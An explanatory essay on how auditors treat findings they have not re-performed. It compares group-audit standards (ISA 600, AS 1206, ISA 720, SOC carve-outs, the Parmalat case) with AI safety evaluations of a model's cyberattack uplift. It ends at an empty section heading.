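# Reliance on third-party audit findings that have not been independently re-performed

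## What is an audit finding that has not been re-performed?

An audit finding is a conclusion that an auditor or evaluator reaches by examining something, such as that a warehouse holds the stock listed in a company's books or that an AI model failed a set of hacking tasks. Auditors often receive findings that somebody else produced. Re-performing such a finding means independently repeating the test behind it. *AS 1105*, the evidence standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the US regulator of company auditors, defines re-performance as independently executing a procedure that the company's own staff carried out first. AI evaluators can use the word in the same way for a test that a developer or another laboratory ran first. Reading about the test or questioning the people who ran it does not count as re-performance.

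A finding that nobody has re-performed may be perfectly correct. The difficulty is what a second auditor can honestly say about it.

Suppose a lead auditor, the party that writes the report and answers for its conclusions, has to say whether a new AI model could help a novice carry out a cyberattack. It has done a little testing itself and has two results from others. Another provider, a separate testing firm, had the model try to break into a series of simulated company networks and reports that the model never got all the way in. The developer, the company that built the model, gave novices some hacking exercises, let half of them use the model and the other half only a search engine, and found no real difference between the groups. Both results are clean, meaning that neither points to danger, and the lead auditor has not repeated either test.

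The developer published its result in a system card, the report that a developer issues with a model to describe its tests and safeguards. The other provider ran its test through a harness, the software that supplies a model with prompts, tools and memory during a test. A harness that cuts the model off after twenty commands can make a capable model look harmless. Both tests also depended on elicitation, the testers' effort to draw out a model's full ability. Novices who have never used an AI system may get little from one that would be useful to them after an hour's training. Each test ran on a checkpoint, a saved version of the model, which may not be the version released to the public.

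Clean results need more checking than alarming ones. The PCAOB's *AS 2201*, which covers audits of a company's internal controls, notes that an auditor generally needs less evidence to conclude that a control is failing than to conclude that it works. The same holds for the model. A single genuine, properly recorded break-in nearly proves that the model can break in, but a long run of failures is equally consistent with an incapable model and a bad test.

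### Ways of checking a finding

For tests of controls (the procedures a company uses to prevent or catch errors in its accounts), the PCAOB ranks the auditor's options by how much evidence they ordinarily produce, from least to most: inquiry, observation, inspection of documents and re-performance. Its international counterpart, the IAASB (2026), is revising its own evidence standard and taking comments until December 15, 2026. The PCAOB's ranking applies fairly well to AI evaluation, with some additions. An outsider can rescore the raw data from an AI test, and an evaluator can often test the same claim with a different method.

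The weakest check is for the lead auditor to ask the other provider how long the model had on each network, which hacking tools it could use and which checkpoint was tested. This can expose a large gap in a few minutes. But a provider that made a mistake without noticing it will answer in good faith and still be wrong, and the PCAOB does not accept inquiry alone as support for a conclusion that a control is effective.

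The lead auditor can judge whether the test fits the claim by reading the full report. In this case it does not fit very well, because a model could fail to break into a network unaided and still be quite good at coaching a beginner through it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are AI developers, describes this kind of work as methodology review in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). In a similar example, reviewers ask whether "capture the flag" exercises, in which the player hunts for a hidden string on a deliberately vulnerable system, measure real offensive ability or only skill at puzzles. The Forum concedes that such a review cannot catch faults that emerge only when the test is running.

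A report may also leave out what the reader most needs to judge the audit. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports on frontier AI systems, some by developers and some by third parties, from 0 to 2 on how fully they disclosed various matters. The average was 0.35 for the testers' access and resources, and 0.15 for how the auditors were chosen and who paid them. Because the scores measure only disclosure, a low one does not prove that the testing was bad, but it does mean that a reader who has only the report has little way to judge the testing.

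The logs and working papers let the lead auditor examine the runs themselves, not just the write-up. The transcripts might show that a server in the simulated network was down in a third of the attempts, or that the model kept declining to attack and the testers counted each refusal as an inability. Either discovery would change the meaning of the clean result, and the auditor might not have learned of it from the report alone. Watching the runs as they happen gives similar evidence, but as the PCAOB points out, observation covers only the time when it takes place, and people may work differently when someone is watching. Logs cover only the runs that the provider kept and handed over, and they cannot show what the model would have done with a better harness.

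The PCAOB defines recalculation as checking the mathematical accuracy of information. This suits the developer's novice study, where the lead auditor can recompute the averages if it has each participant's score. With the same data, it can go a little beyond arithmetic and check whether the result depends on a few people whom the developer dropped, or whether the groups were so small that the study could easily have missed a real difference. But it cannot tell from the scores how the graders arrived at them. If they gave credit for attacks that would never have worked, the study's answer will be wrong even though the arithmetic is right.

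To re-perform the other provider's test, the lead auditor's own staff would run the same tasks with the same harness and checkpoint. The Frontier Model Forum, which calls this replication, reports that it often reveals problems the original testers missed: implementation errors, surprising sensitivity to small changes in the prompt, biased scoring, or the effect of settings such as temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. The lead auditor also no longer has to rely on someone else's account of what happened. But re-performance repeats any flaws in the test's design. If the harness stops the model after twenty commands, the lead auditor will reproduce the same misleading zero. A model can also give different outputs to the same prompt, so a single re-run with a different result is weak evidence that the first test was faulty.

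The last check is to test the same claim by a different method. The lead auditor could recruit its own novices and have them attack a realistic practice network with the model's help, or it could have experienced hackers build a better harness. Only this check can avoid a flaw in the original design. The Frontier Model Forum argues that confidence in a claim increases when independent parties reach similar conclusions by different methods. That seems right as long as the methods do not share a weakness.

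Testing a claim with a different method may not be the strongest check for every purpose, because it may not show whether the original finding was sound. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) tabulates studies of "uplift", the improvement that people get from AI help with tasks relevant to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The results range from no significant uplift, in a randomised red-team exercise by Mouton and colleagues (2024), to a 4.16-fold gain in accuracy for 57 novices working on computer-based tasks. The studies used different models as well as different methods, so we can't attribute the spread to either, and none of the results refutes another. If novices did well with the model in the lead auditor's own study, the auditor would have good reason to doubt the developer's conclusion, but would still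 not know whether the developer had run its study badly or had asked an easier question.

### Three treatments, and who answers for each

Once the lead auditor has checked a finding as far as it can, it has to decide how to handle the finding in the report.

The lead auditor can adopt the finding by using it as evidence for its own conclusion and taking responsibility for it. The auditor then writes that the model offers novices little help with cyberattacks, based partly on results from the other provider's networks. If those networks turn out to have been broken, readers can hold the lead auditor to account. Adoption does not strictly require re-performance, and an auditor might instead review the logs carefully. Whether that is enough depends on how much rests on the finding and what else supports it.

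A lead auditor can divide responsibility with another auditor by relying on the other's work and stating in the report that the other is responsible for that part. American financial auditors have set wording for this. The PCAOB's *AS 1206* includes a specimen opinion in which the lead auditor's opinion on a subsidiary is, for the amounts concerned, "based solely on the report of Firm ABC". This tells the reader which firm is responsible for which part. The arrangement makes sense because Firm ABC is itself an auditor, with professional duties and a report of its own. A firm that tests AI systems may have nothing comparable, and a developer can hardly fill Firm ABC's role in an examination of its own model.

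The lead auditor can also cite the finding as unvalidated, which means reporting it, stating that it has not checked it, and giving it no part in its own conclusion. The developer is then responsible for the result, while the lead auditor is responsible for describing it accurately and keeping it out of its own reasoning. The PCAOB defines audit evidence as all the information that an auditor uses to reach the conclusions behind its opinion. By that definition, a finding cited as unvalidated is not evidence for the opinion, even though it appears in the report.

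Dividing responsibility for a finding and citing it as unvalidated can look alike, because in both the lead auditor names another party and disclaims the work. They differ in whether the conclusion relies on the finding. An auditor can easily switch from one treatment to another without noticing. For example, an auditor might write that the developer found no uplift and that the auditor did not verify this, then write two paragraphs later that "the evidence taken together" suggests low risk. If that evidence includes the developer's study, the auditor has adopted the finding despite the earlier disclaimer.

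The lead auditor may treat its two borrowed results differently. It might adopt the other provider's finding after closely reviewing the transcripts, but cite the developer's as unvalidated because it has seen only the system card. It should not use either result to support the other. The PCAOB warns that more evidence of the same type cannot make up for poor quality, and two clean results that the auditor has not re-performed may both be clean because of the same flaw, such as weak elicitation.

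### Why evaluators often cannot run the test again

A lead auditor often can't run the tests itself, and in some kinds of assessment nobody expects it to. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Buck, who works at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, distinguishes fact generation, where an organisation produces new facts about a model by testing it, from evidence analysis, where an organisation weighs facts that already exist. He suspects that in the period of greatest risk third parties should generate only a small part of the relevant facts and the company should report the rest, which would leave an analyst several steps removed from whoever produced a given fact. If he is right, an overall risk assessment will consist largely of findings that its writers have not re-performed.

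Few publicly reported AI test results can be compared with a second party's result. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) gathered about 102,000 reported results on 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, and found that only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. The count omits re-runs that stayed private, so the true share of pairs tested by only one party is probably somewhat lower.

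Lack of access is one obstacle to re-performing a test. Suppose the other provider tested the model before release, under a since-expired agreement that let it use a version with the safeguards switched off. The lead auditor can query the released model like any customer, but that model may refuse the requests that made up the test. The tested checkpoint may also be unavailable, if the developer kept training and did not preserve the old version or will not serve it again. The Frontier Model Forum notes that replication may require a near-identical model version and complete documentation, from the exact prompts to the scoring rubrics, and that these are often hard to get.

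The documentation is usually less complete than that. Reuel and colleagues checked whether published results came with the basic settings needed to repeat them, such as the temperature, output length limit and prompt template. At least one was missing in 96.5% of cases. Where a developer and a third party had both reported results, the third parties had filled in 16.6% of these fields and the developers 0.0%. A lead auditor working from the system card alone would therefore have to guess the settings, which would make the re-run a new test rather than a repeat of the original.

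Evaluators have good reason to keep test items secret, because a developer that has seen them can train its next model on them, knowingly or not, which makes the test worthless. Some items, such as a working attack on real software, are too dangerous to share just so that colleagues can check a score. The developer may also have used techniques it regards as trade secrets to draw out the model's abilities.

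Much of the rest cannot be re-performed for lack of time or computing power, and studies with human participants are the hardest to repeat. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports a randomised trial (2026) of whether AI models help novices with five laboratory tasks. The trial needed approval from an ethics board and took eight weeks, with 39 four-hour sessions in a biosafety level 2 laboratory. An auditor with a few weeks before a model's release could not repeat it at any price. A repeat a year later would reveal little about current systems, because the models tested would be old by then.

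Partial re-performance is sometimes possible. According to the Frontier Model Forum, assessors who replicate findings more commonly focus on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a decision threshold than re-run everything. The lead auditor in the case might ask to repeat the tests on only the two or three networks in which the model got furthest. If the other provider replies that its access to the model has lapsed and sends its logs instead, and the developer offers only the system card, the lead auditor can inspect the provider's finding but not re-run it, and can only read the developer's.

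## What may a financial auditor do with another auditor's work?

Financial auditors face the same problem when a company has subsidiaries that other firms audit. Suppose a manufacturer owns a dozen subsidiaries, including B Company, a foreign one with its own auditor. The parent publishes one set of accounts for the whole group, adding the subsidiaries' figures to its own and cancelling out whatever they sold or lent to one another. One firm signs the opinion on those accounts. Its opinion covers the total that includes the stock in B Company's warehouse, even if its staff have never visited the warehouse.

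Accountants call this a group audit. International standards call the signing firm the group auditor, and the PCAOB calls it the lead auditor. Suppose B Company holds 20 percent of the group's assets and earns 22 percent of its revenue, the shares used in an example report in the PCAOB's *AS 1205 ARM Amendment*. B Company is then too large for the group auditor to leave out of the audit. Under the international rule, the group auditor must take responsibility for the work on B Company, but in the United States it may instead divide responsibility with B Company's auditor.

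### The international rule

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes standards that auditors follow in many countries. Its current standard for group audits, *International Standard on Auditing 600 (Revised)* (2022), or ISA 600, applies to periods beginning on or after December 15, 2023. It treats B Company's auditor, the "component auditor", as a member of the group auditor's team, even if the two belong to different firms. The group auditor therefore has to manage the component auditor's work much as it would manage the work of its own staff.

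Before any testing begins, the partner in charge must judge whether the group auditor will be able to involve itself sufficiently in the work on B Company, and must determine that the component auditor has the competence and time to do it. The group auditor also asks the component auditor to confirm that it will cooperate. If the partner has serious concerns about any of these points, the group auditor must gather the evidence on B Company without the component auditor's help. The same applies if the component auditor breaks the independence rules, and the group auditor cannot remedy the consequences of a breach just by reading the component auditor's report carefully. However, the IAASB's *Basis for Conclusions* (2022) makes clear that a breach does not automatically disqualify the component auditor's work if someone can remedy the consequences.

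The group auditor then sets the size of error that the component auditor should plan its tests around. This has to be smaller than the figure for the group as a whole because errors in different subsidiaries can add up. If an error of €10 million would matter to the group's investors, five subsidiaries that each overstate profit by €3 million will together mislead them by €15 million, even though no single auditor has found an error above €10 million. The IAASB calls this aggregation risk.

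During the work, the partner takes responsibility for directing and supervising the component auditor and reviewing its work, paying most attention to areas where errors are most likely or the accounts depend heavily on judgment. In the riskiest areas, the component auditor may choose its own tests, but the group auditor has to evaluate whether they are appropriately designed and performed. If B Company's stock is hard to value, the group auditor needs to know how the component auditor is valuing it.

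When the component auditor has finished, it reports the errors it found above an agreed threshold, whether or not B Company corrected them, along with weaknesses in controls, signs of bias in management's estimates, any suspected fraud and its overall conclusions. The group auditor discusses whatever is significant and decides whether it needs to read more of the working papers. The IAASB leaves that to judgment, but the group auditor will usually have to read more if it has done less to supervise the work or knows less about the component auditor's abilities. If the work is inadequate, the group auditor decides what else to do and who should do it. Finally, it decides whether the evidence from the whole group is enough to support its opinion.

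None of these steps requires the group auditor to re-perform the component auditor's tests. It can adopt B Company's stock count without counting anything, because it helped plan the count, checked who was doing it and reviewed the results. This is a fairly demanding kind of adoption, and much of its strength comes from what the group auditor did before the count. An AI evaluator that receives a finished result can review the work but can no longer direct it. In the cyberattack case, the lead auditor had no influence over the other provider's harness or which checkpoint it tested. The other provider would also fall outside the IAASB's definition of a component auditor, which covers only auditors who do their work for the purposes of the group audit.

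The group auditor's published report must not mention the component auditor unless law or regulation requires it. If so, the report must also state that the mention does not diminish the group auditor's responsibility. An ordinary reader of the accounts will therefore not usually learn from the audit report that another firm examined a fifth of the group. However, the group auditor must tell the company's board about any concerns over the quality of a component auditor's work and how those concerns were addressed.

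ISA 620, a separate IAASB standard, sets much the same rules for outside specialists. An auditor of an oil company may hire a geologist to estimate the company's reserves, though the auditor probably could not repeat the geologist's work even with unlimited time. The auditor must still evaluate the geologist's competence and objectivity, and whether the assumptions, methods and source data make sense. The auditor remains solely responsible for the opinion. If the opinion is clean, the report must not mention the geologist unless the law requires it. If the opinion is not clean, the report may mention the geologist's work to explain why, but must say that this does not reduce the auditor's responsibility.

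### The passage on division of responsibility

The older version of ISA 600, the IAASB's *Using the Work of Another Auditor*, was less strict. It required the signing firm, which it called the "principal auditor", to consider the other auditor's competence and obtain evidence that its work was adequate. The principal auditor could get this evidence by discussing the other auditor's procedures, reading its working papers or reviewing a written summary, such as a questionnaire or checklist. If the two firms were affiliated and already inspected each other's work, the principal auditor might not have to do any of these.

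In the last paragraph, the IAASB described the ordinary procedures as desirable but acknowledged that some countries allowed a principal auditor to rely solely on another auditor's report when forming its opinion on part of a group. A principal auditor that did this had to say so clearly and indicate how large a part the other auditor had covered. It did not have to obtain evidence that the other auditor's work was adequate. It would still ordinarily consider the other auditor's competence, explain what it needed and how it would use the work, and obtain written confirmation of the other auditor's independence and compliance with the accounting and auditing requirements.

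The IAASB began revising the standard in 2002. Its first draft, in December 2003, still let auditors divide responsibility where national rules allowed it, and commenters disagreed widely. The second draft, in March 2005, removed the option. Accounting Today's *IAASB issues new proposal on handling of group audits* called the question one of the most controversial the board had discussed. The board unanimously approved the final text in July 2007, to apply to audits of periods beginning on or after December 15, 2009.

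The IAASB's *Basis for Conclusions* (2007), which its staff prepared, gives the reasoning. The partner who signs is responsible for an opinion on the whole group and needs enough evidence to support it. The group auditor therefore has to decide what work to do on each component, and this work is the same whether the auditor accepts full responsibility or divides it. So if the group auditor cannot get enough evidence about B Company, it has a scope limitation, even if it names B Company's auditor. A scope limitation is a gap in the evidence that may force the group auditor to qualify or withhold its opinion.

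This argument depends on the claim that the work is the same whether or not an auditor divides responsibility. But under the old standard, an auditor that divided responsibility could ordinarily skip most of the checks. The board was deciding what the work ought to be, on the view that another auditor's signed report is not enough evidence by itself. Anyone who thinks a signed report from the right kind of auditor can be enough has no reason to accept the conclusion.

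The board also dropped the idea of lighter checks for auditors from the same network of firms. In a statement accompanying its third draft, the IAASB (2006) said that such relationships vary in strength and could not alone determine how much work the group auditor should do. Shared training and inspections still count in the other auditor's favour, but the group auditor has to judge how much weight they deserve in each case.

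### How American auditors divide responsibility

The United States kept the option of dividing responsibility with another auditor. The rule for listed companies is AS 1206, which the PCAOB adopted in June 2022. It replaced an older standard, AS 1205, for fiscal years ending on or after December 15, 2024, according to an alert from the Center for Audit Quality, an American body for public company auditors (CAQ (2024)). CPA Practice Advisor (2022) reported the PCAOB's view that auditors seldom divide responsibility. A lead auditor that does so does not supervise the other firm, which the PCAOB calls the "referred-to auditor".

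The PCAOB sets conditions on the other firm in place of supervision. B Company's auditor must state in writing that it is independent and properly licensed. It must also represent that it carried out its audit and issued its report under PCAOB standards. The lead auditor must make inquiries and satisfy itself that the firm knows those standards, the accounting rules and the reporting requirements of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator. The firm must be registered with the PCAOB if it played a substantial role in the audit, or if B Company is itself a listed company, a broker or a dealer.

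The lead auditor must determine that someone tests how B Company's figures go into the group accounts, including the dealings between B Company and the rest of the group. Otherwise, two competent audits could both leave this step unexamined. If B Company keeps its books under different accounting rules, one of the two auditors must audit the conversion, and the lead auditor's report must identify which one.

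The lead auditor's report must name the other firm and state clearly, in both the opinion and the basis-for-opinion section, which part each auditor covered. It must also give the size of the other firm's part, for example as a dollar amount or as a percentage of total assets or revenue. The sample wording for the older AS 1205 mentioned only "other auditors", whereas its replacement has a space for the firm's name. If the other firm's opinion was not clean, the lead auditor must mention this in its report unless the matter is clearly trivial to the group.

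For audits outside the PCAOB's jurisdiction, such as those of most private companies, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) has a similar rule, AU-C 600. The AICPA's *Omnibus Statement on Auditing Standards* (2013) gave the rule roughly its present form. A group auditor may refer to B Company's auditor only if that auditor's work met the relevant requirements of American auditing standards and its report doesn't restrict who may use it. The group auditor may accept a statement in the other auditor's report that it followed American standards as sufficient. If the other auditor used different standards, the group auditor must judge whether the work met those requirements. The AICPA considers audits under the IAASB's standards more likely to meet them than audits under other foreign standards.

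The other auditor can also perform extra procedures to close the gap, but the group auditor's report must then disclose that the other auditor did so. As under the PCAOB's rule, the report must make clear that another auditor audited the component and how large the component was.

The AICPA's new standard, SAS 149, will replace the current text for periods ending on or after December 15, 2026. The Journal of Accountancy's *SAS 149 is coming* reports that the new standard keeps both options. The main change here is a useful one in terminology. Until now the AICPA has used "component auditor" both for firms whose work the group auditor takes responsibility for and for firms it only refers to. SAS 149 calls the latter "referred-to auditors" and places them outside the audit team.

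### Dividing responsibility is still reliance

The lead auditor gives an opinion on the whole group's accounts, including B Company's, even when its report names Firm ABC as B Company's auditor. The PCAOB's specimen report describes Firm ABC's report as part of the "reasonable basis" for that opinion. If Firm ABC withdrew its report, the lead auditor would have nothing to support its opinion on a fifth of the group's assets. The PCAOB's older *AS 1205* stated explicitly that a reference to another auditor does not qualify the opinion.

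If the lead auditor doubts that Firm ABC is qualified or that its audit followed PCAOB standards, the lead auditor must do the necessary work on B Company itself, qualify or disclaim its opinion, or withdraw from the engagement. It may not mention Firm ABC's finding, say that it has not checked it, and still give a clean opinion on the whole group. More generally, an auditor cannot cite a finding as unvalidated and leave it out of its conclusion when the conclusion covers the same subject.

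An AI evaluator might run into the same problem. If it concludes that a model offers little help with cyberattacks of any kind, and its only evidence on network attacks is the other provider's test, disclaiming that test leaves part of the conclusion unsupported. The evaluator would have to narrow the conclusion to what it tested itself or accept that it is relying on the provider.

### Sole or divided responsibility?

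Investors buy shares in the group and read an opinion about the group. They have no practical way to judge Firm ABC, which may be a small firm in a country they know nothing about. Making the lead auditor solely responsible gives investors one firm to hold to account. It also gives the lead auditor a stronger reason to find out how good the component auditor's work is than it would have if it could pass the responsibility on.

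Sole responsibility also makes it more likely that someone considers errors across the whole group. Under ISA 600 (Revised), the component auditor has to report the errors that B Company left uncorrected, and the group auditor can add them to the errors from other subsidiaries. AS 1206 itself has no matching list of what Firm ABC must report, so a lead auditor might get an honest clean opinion from Firm ABC and never hear about several small overstatements.

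There were also good arguments for keeping divided responsibility. Some commenters on the IAASB's drafts thought that readers of the accounts were entitled to know when another firm had audited part of the group. Under the IAASB's rule, the report omits this. Under the American rules, it gives the other firm's name and the share it audited, and an investor who learned that a little-known firm had audited 40 percent of the assets might well have questions.

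Others pointed to cases where the group auditor cannot get enough access to the other auditor's work. The standard example is a company in which the parent owns a large stake but which it does not control. The parent accounts for it by the "equity method", recording a share of the company's profits and net assets, but cannot order it to give the parent's auditor access to its records. AS 1205 recognised that reviewing the other auditor's work might sometimes be impracticable. In that situation, dividing responsibility at least shows accurately which auditor examined what, whereas a group auditor that claims sole responsibility for work it could not examine is giving assurance it cannot support.

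If the group's management blocks access to another auditor's work, and the gap in evidence is serious enough to rule out any opinion, the IAASB requires the group auditor to decline the engagement or withdraw where the law allows it, and otherwise to disclaim an opinion. If the obstacle is a company that the parent does not control, the IAASB lets the auditor judge whether other evidence is enough. It also suggests that the auditor may ask whether the lack of access is consistent with the parent's claim that the equity method is appropriate. A parent with too little influence to arrange a conversation with the other auditor should perhaps account for its stake differently. Asking this will sometimes expose a real problem, but it will not help a group auditor whose client has the influence it claims and still cannot get the working papers.

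The US Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government, told the IAASB that it seriously doubted whether the 2005 draft was viable for large, complex and diverse entities (GAO (2005)). Closely supervising dozens of other auditors takes a great deal of time, and it can also reduce the quality of the work. When the IAASB consulted on its latest revision in 2020, respondents objected that the draft seemed to presume that the group auditor should take over much of the component auditors' work. They warned that a group auditor working from headquarters could miss risks that a local auditor, who knows the language, law and business practices, would notice. The IAASB changed the text to give component auditors more prominence. This suggests that a firm which bears all the responsibility may be tempted to do too much of the work itself, including work that component auditors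 would do better.

For an ordinary subsidiary, the case for sole responsibility seems stronger to me in principle, but a standard can require it only where the group auditor has access to the other auditor's work.

In the remaining cases, the American rules replace access with other safeguards: a licence, registration, common standards and a regulator that can punish the other firm. Without them, only the disclosure is left, and even that would be hard to copy in an AI safety report, because there is no obvious way to state what percentage of a "low risk" conclusion rests on one provider's network test.

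### Parmalat

A fraud like the one at Parmalat, an Italian dairy group that collapsed in December 2003, can go undetected under both sets of rules. Deloitte audited the group, but Grant Thornton audited Bonlat, a Cayman Islands subsidiary whose books showed billions of euros in a bank account that did not exist. Deloitte's opinion on the group therefore depended on a balance that another firm had examined.

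The dates give some reason to doubt that Parmalat led the IAASB to abolish divided responsibility. The board had started its revision the year before Parmalat collapsed, and in May 2003 the European Commission's representative had already told the board's advisory group that the Commission preferred sole responsibility. A commentator named York told The Accountant that Parmalat was an example of poor communication in a group audit but had no direct link with the new standard, ISA 600. He thought the standard largely codified what auditors were already doing.

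Under the current ISA 600, a balance of that size in an offshore subsidiary ought to count as a high-risk area. The group auditor would have to evaluate how the component auditor had tested it, and would have good reason to ask for the working papers. Reading them might expose the problem if they showed that the component auditor had let the company handle the correspondence with the bank. But if they contained only a convincing forged letter, the group auditor could read the whole file and still believe the balance was genuine.

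Under AS 1206, the lead auditor would have collected the other firm's representations and disclosed to investors what share of the group's assets that firm had audited, but nobody would have tested the balance a second time.

The most reliable check was for the group auditor to write directly to the bank, using contact details the auditor had found independently. Neither set of rules specifically requires this kind of re-performance, but both allow it. It would have taken little work, because it involved a single balance, and that balance was large enough to determine whether the group was solvent.

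## How do audit reports carry information the auditor does not vouch for?

Audit reports often appear in documents that contain a lot of material the auditor has not audited. The auditor also does not rely on this material, unlike another firm's work on a subsidiary. Accountants have standard ways of presenting such material, which are financial auditing's closest equivalent to citing a finding while stating that it has not been validated.

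### The rest of the annual report

A company usually publishes its audited accounts in an annual report, along with a chairman's statement, a review of the year and perhaps some remarks on strategy. The IAASB calls everything in the annual report except the accounts and the auditor's report "other information". Its *International Standard on Auditing (ISA) 720 (Revised)* (2015) requires the auditor to read this material, but the auditor's opinion does not cover it, and the auditor need not collect any evidence beyond what it needs for its opinion on the accounts.

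Suppose a manufacturer's chairman writes that sales rose to €410 million, that the new factory ran at full capacity all year and that customers have never been happier. The auditor has to compare a selection of figures, such as the sales figure, with the accounts. The accounts do not show how busy the factory was, but if audit staff visited in June and found half the machines idle, the auditor has to consider the chairman's claim in light of that visit. The auditor probably knows nothing about how happy the customers are, and for claims like that it only has to stay alert for signs that something is wrong.

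If the auditor notices a contradiction, it discusses it with management and, if necessary, does more work to find the cause. The chairman may be wrong, the accounts may be wrong, or the auditor may have misunderstood the business, for example if the machines were idle for only a week of maintenance. If the chairman is wrong, the auditor asks management to correct the statement, and goes to the board if management refuses. If the board also refuses, the auditor can describe the error in its own report or, where the law allows, withdraw from the audit. An auditor that discovers the error after signing has to try to tell readers about it, as far as its legal rights and duties permit.

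The IAASB imposes these duties on auditors for material outside the opinion because a contradiction may reveal an error in the accounts, and because a false statement printed beside sound accounts can make people doubt the accounts. Ethical rules also forbid auditors from being knowingly associated with information they believe is materially misleading. An omission can be misleading too. If a company sets out to list the performance measures its managers use and leaves one out, the auditor may have to object even though every number listed is right.

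The auditor's report deals with this material in a separate section, normally headed "Other Information". The auditor identifies the documents concerned and states that management is responsible for the material. The IAASB's model wording continues, "Our opinion on the financial statements does not cover the other information". After explaining its duty to read the material, the auditor either describes an uncorrected error or writes, "We have nothing to report in this regard." That sentence means only that the auditor read the material and did not conclude that any of it was materially wrong, though a hurried reader could take it for a mild endorsement.

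The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), Britain's audit regulator, will require auditors to do more work on a company's other information for periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026. Its *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 720 (Revised May 2026)* (2026) requires them to learn, as far as necessary, how the company prepares this information and which laws apply to it, and to carry out whatever procedures they judge necessary to identify material inconsistencies. The audit opinion still won't cover this information unless the auditor's report explicitly says so. The extra work should catch more errors, but it will also make it harder for readers to understand why auditors do not vouch for items such as the chairman's statement.

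### Leaving a subcontractor out

Many companies pay outside firms to run their payroll or store their data. Each customer may want to know whether the service company's controls are effective, but it would be wasteful for every customer to send its own auditor. The service company therefore hires one auditor to examine its controls and gives the report to all its customers. In the United States these are called SOC (System and Organization Controls) reports. A SOC 1 report covers controls that affect customers' financial reporting, while a SOC 2 report covers matters such as security and confidentiality.

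The service company may itself depend on a subcontractor. The IAASB's standard for SOC 1-type reports, which Malaysia has adopted as the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3402* (2022), allows two ways of dealing with this. Under the inclusive method, the service company describes the subcontractor's controls along with its own, and the auditor examines both. Under the carve-out method, the service company describes what the subcontractor does but not the subcontractor's controls, and the auditor does not examine those controls. The auditor still examines the service company's monitoring of the subcontractor, which may include reading an audit report on the subcontractor's controls.

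A SOC 2 report on OneTrust (2025), a company that sells privacy and compliance software, contains a typical carve-out. OneTrust runs its software on Microsoft's Azure cloud service, and Microsoft manages the operating systems of the database servers. OneTrust's auditor, Schellman, writes about the controls needed at Microsoft: "we have not evaluated the suitability of the design or operating effectiveness". Schellman concludes that OneTrust's own controls were good enough to meet its commitments to customers "if complementary subservice organization controls assumed in the design of OneTrust's controls operated effectively".

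The "if" means that Schellman's conclusion assumes Microsoft's controls worked, although Schellman has not tested them. If Microsoft had left a database server open to intruders, Schellman's opinion could still be correct while the data of OneTrust's customers was exposed. The carve-out is therefore a weaker exclusion than the one in an annual report, where the opinion on the accounts doesn't depend on whether the chairman is right about the customers.

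Compass IT Compliance's *Subservice Organizations in SOC Reports* explains that when a service company's report carves out a subcontractor whose controls matter to a customer's accounts, the customer's auditor has to get assurance about those controls in some other way, typically by reading the subcontractor's own SOC report, if it has one. Compass considers the carve-out by far the more common method, partly because the service company can complete its report without the subcontractor's cooperation. Schellman has found that most of its clients choose it because their subcontractors already have SOC reports that customers can read. Schellman advises clients to check whether the subcontractor's auditor gave a clean opinion and whether that auditor noted any failures that could affect them. The method works well when a good report exists and somebody reads it. But the subcontractor's report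 may carve out a further subcontractor, and a customer who stops after one report won't know whether anyone has examined that company.

Auditors do not have to accept every carve-out a client wants. Under ISAE 3402, an auditor must decide before taking the job that the scope is not so narrow that the report is unlikely to be useful to customers. If the client asks to change the scope partway through, the auditor must be satisfied that there is a reasonable justification. This should make it harder for a service company to switch from the inclusive method to a carve-out just after learning that its subcontractor's controls are poor.

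### Management's section of a SOC 2 report

A SOC 2 report may also contain unaudited statements by management. The OneTrust report puts these in Section 5, "Other Information Provided by Management", after almost 40 pages of the auditor's tests and results. Schellman, the auditor, says in its opinion letter that Section 5 is not part of the system description it examined, and that information about OneTrust's response to exceptions "has not been subjected to the procedures applied in the examination".

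An exception is a case in which a control failed a test. Suppose an auditor checks 25 former employees of a service company and finds that two could still log in a month after leaving. Management replies that it has since automated the removal of accounts. Customers will want to know this, because a company that has fixed the problem is less risky than one that has ignored it. But the auditor has only management's word for the fix. If the reply appeared beside the test result with no label, a reader might well assume that the auditor had tested the fix too.

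Auditors use a similar arrangement in SOC 1 reports. One model report in the AICPA's guide, *Illustrative Type 1 Service Auditor’s Report and Management’s Assertion*, is for reports with a section labeled "Other Information Not Covered by the Service Auditor's Report". This label is better than "Other Information" alone because a customer who turns straight to that page will see that the auditor's report does not cover it.

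### What makes the exclusion work

In each of these arrangements, the untested material is in a separate part of the document or, with the carve-out, left out entirely, and the auditor states in its own report that it has not examined that material. Readers can also find out who is responsible for it. In an annual report, management is responsible. In the SOC 2 report, OneTrust is responsible for Section 5 and Microsoft for the cloud service, although Schellman mentions only "a subservice organization" in its letter and readers have to find Microsoft's name in OneTrust's description.

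The auditor must also stay alert to signs that information it does not vouch for is wrong. ISA 720 has the most detailed rules on this, but ISAE 3402 also has requirements on other information, and under a carve-out the auditor still examines how the service company monitors its subcontractor. Without such a duty, a company could print something the auditor knew to be false, and the auditor could use the disclaimer as an excuse. In the cyberattack case, the lead auditor might quote the developer's finding that novices got no real help from the model. If the auditor's own staff had seen the model help a beginner carry out a break-in, the auditor could not honestly print that finding with a disclaimer and leave out what they had seen.

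Even a clearly labelled mention of information the auditor does not vouch for can mislead readers. The PCAOB's auditing interpretation *AI 23* considers an annual report in which management includes a statement of its responsibility for the accounts. It does not let the auditor refer to that statement in a clean audit report, because readers might wrongly conclude that the auditor is giving assurance about management's other claims in it, such as those about internal controls. The IAASB permits the auditor to mention management's material, but only in a section stating that the auditor gives no assurance about it.

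### When leaving it out is not enough

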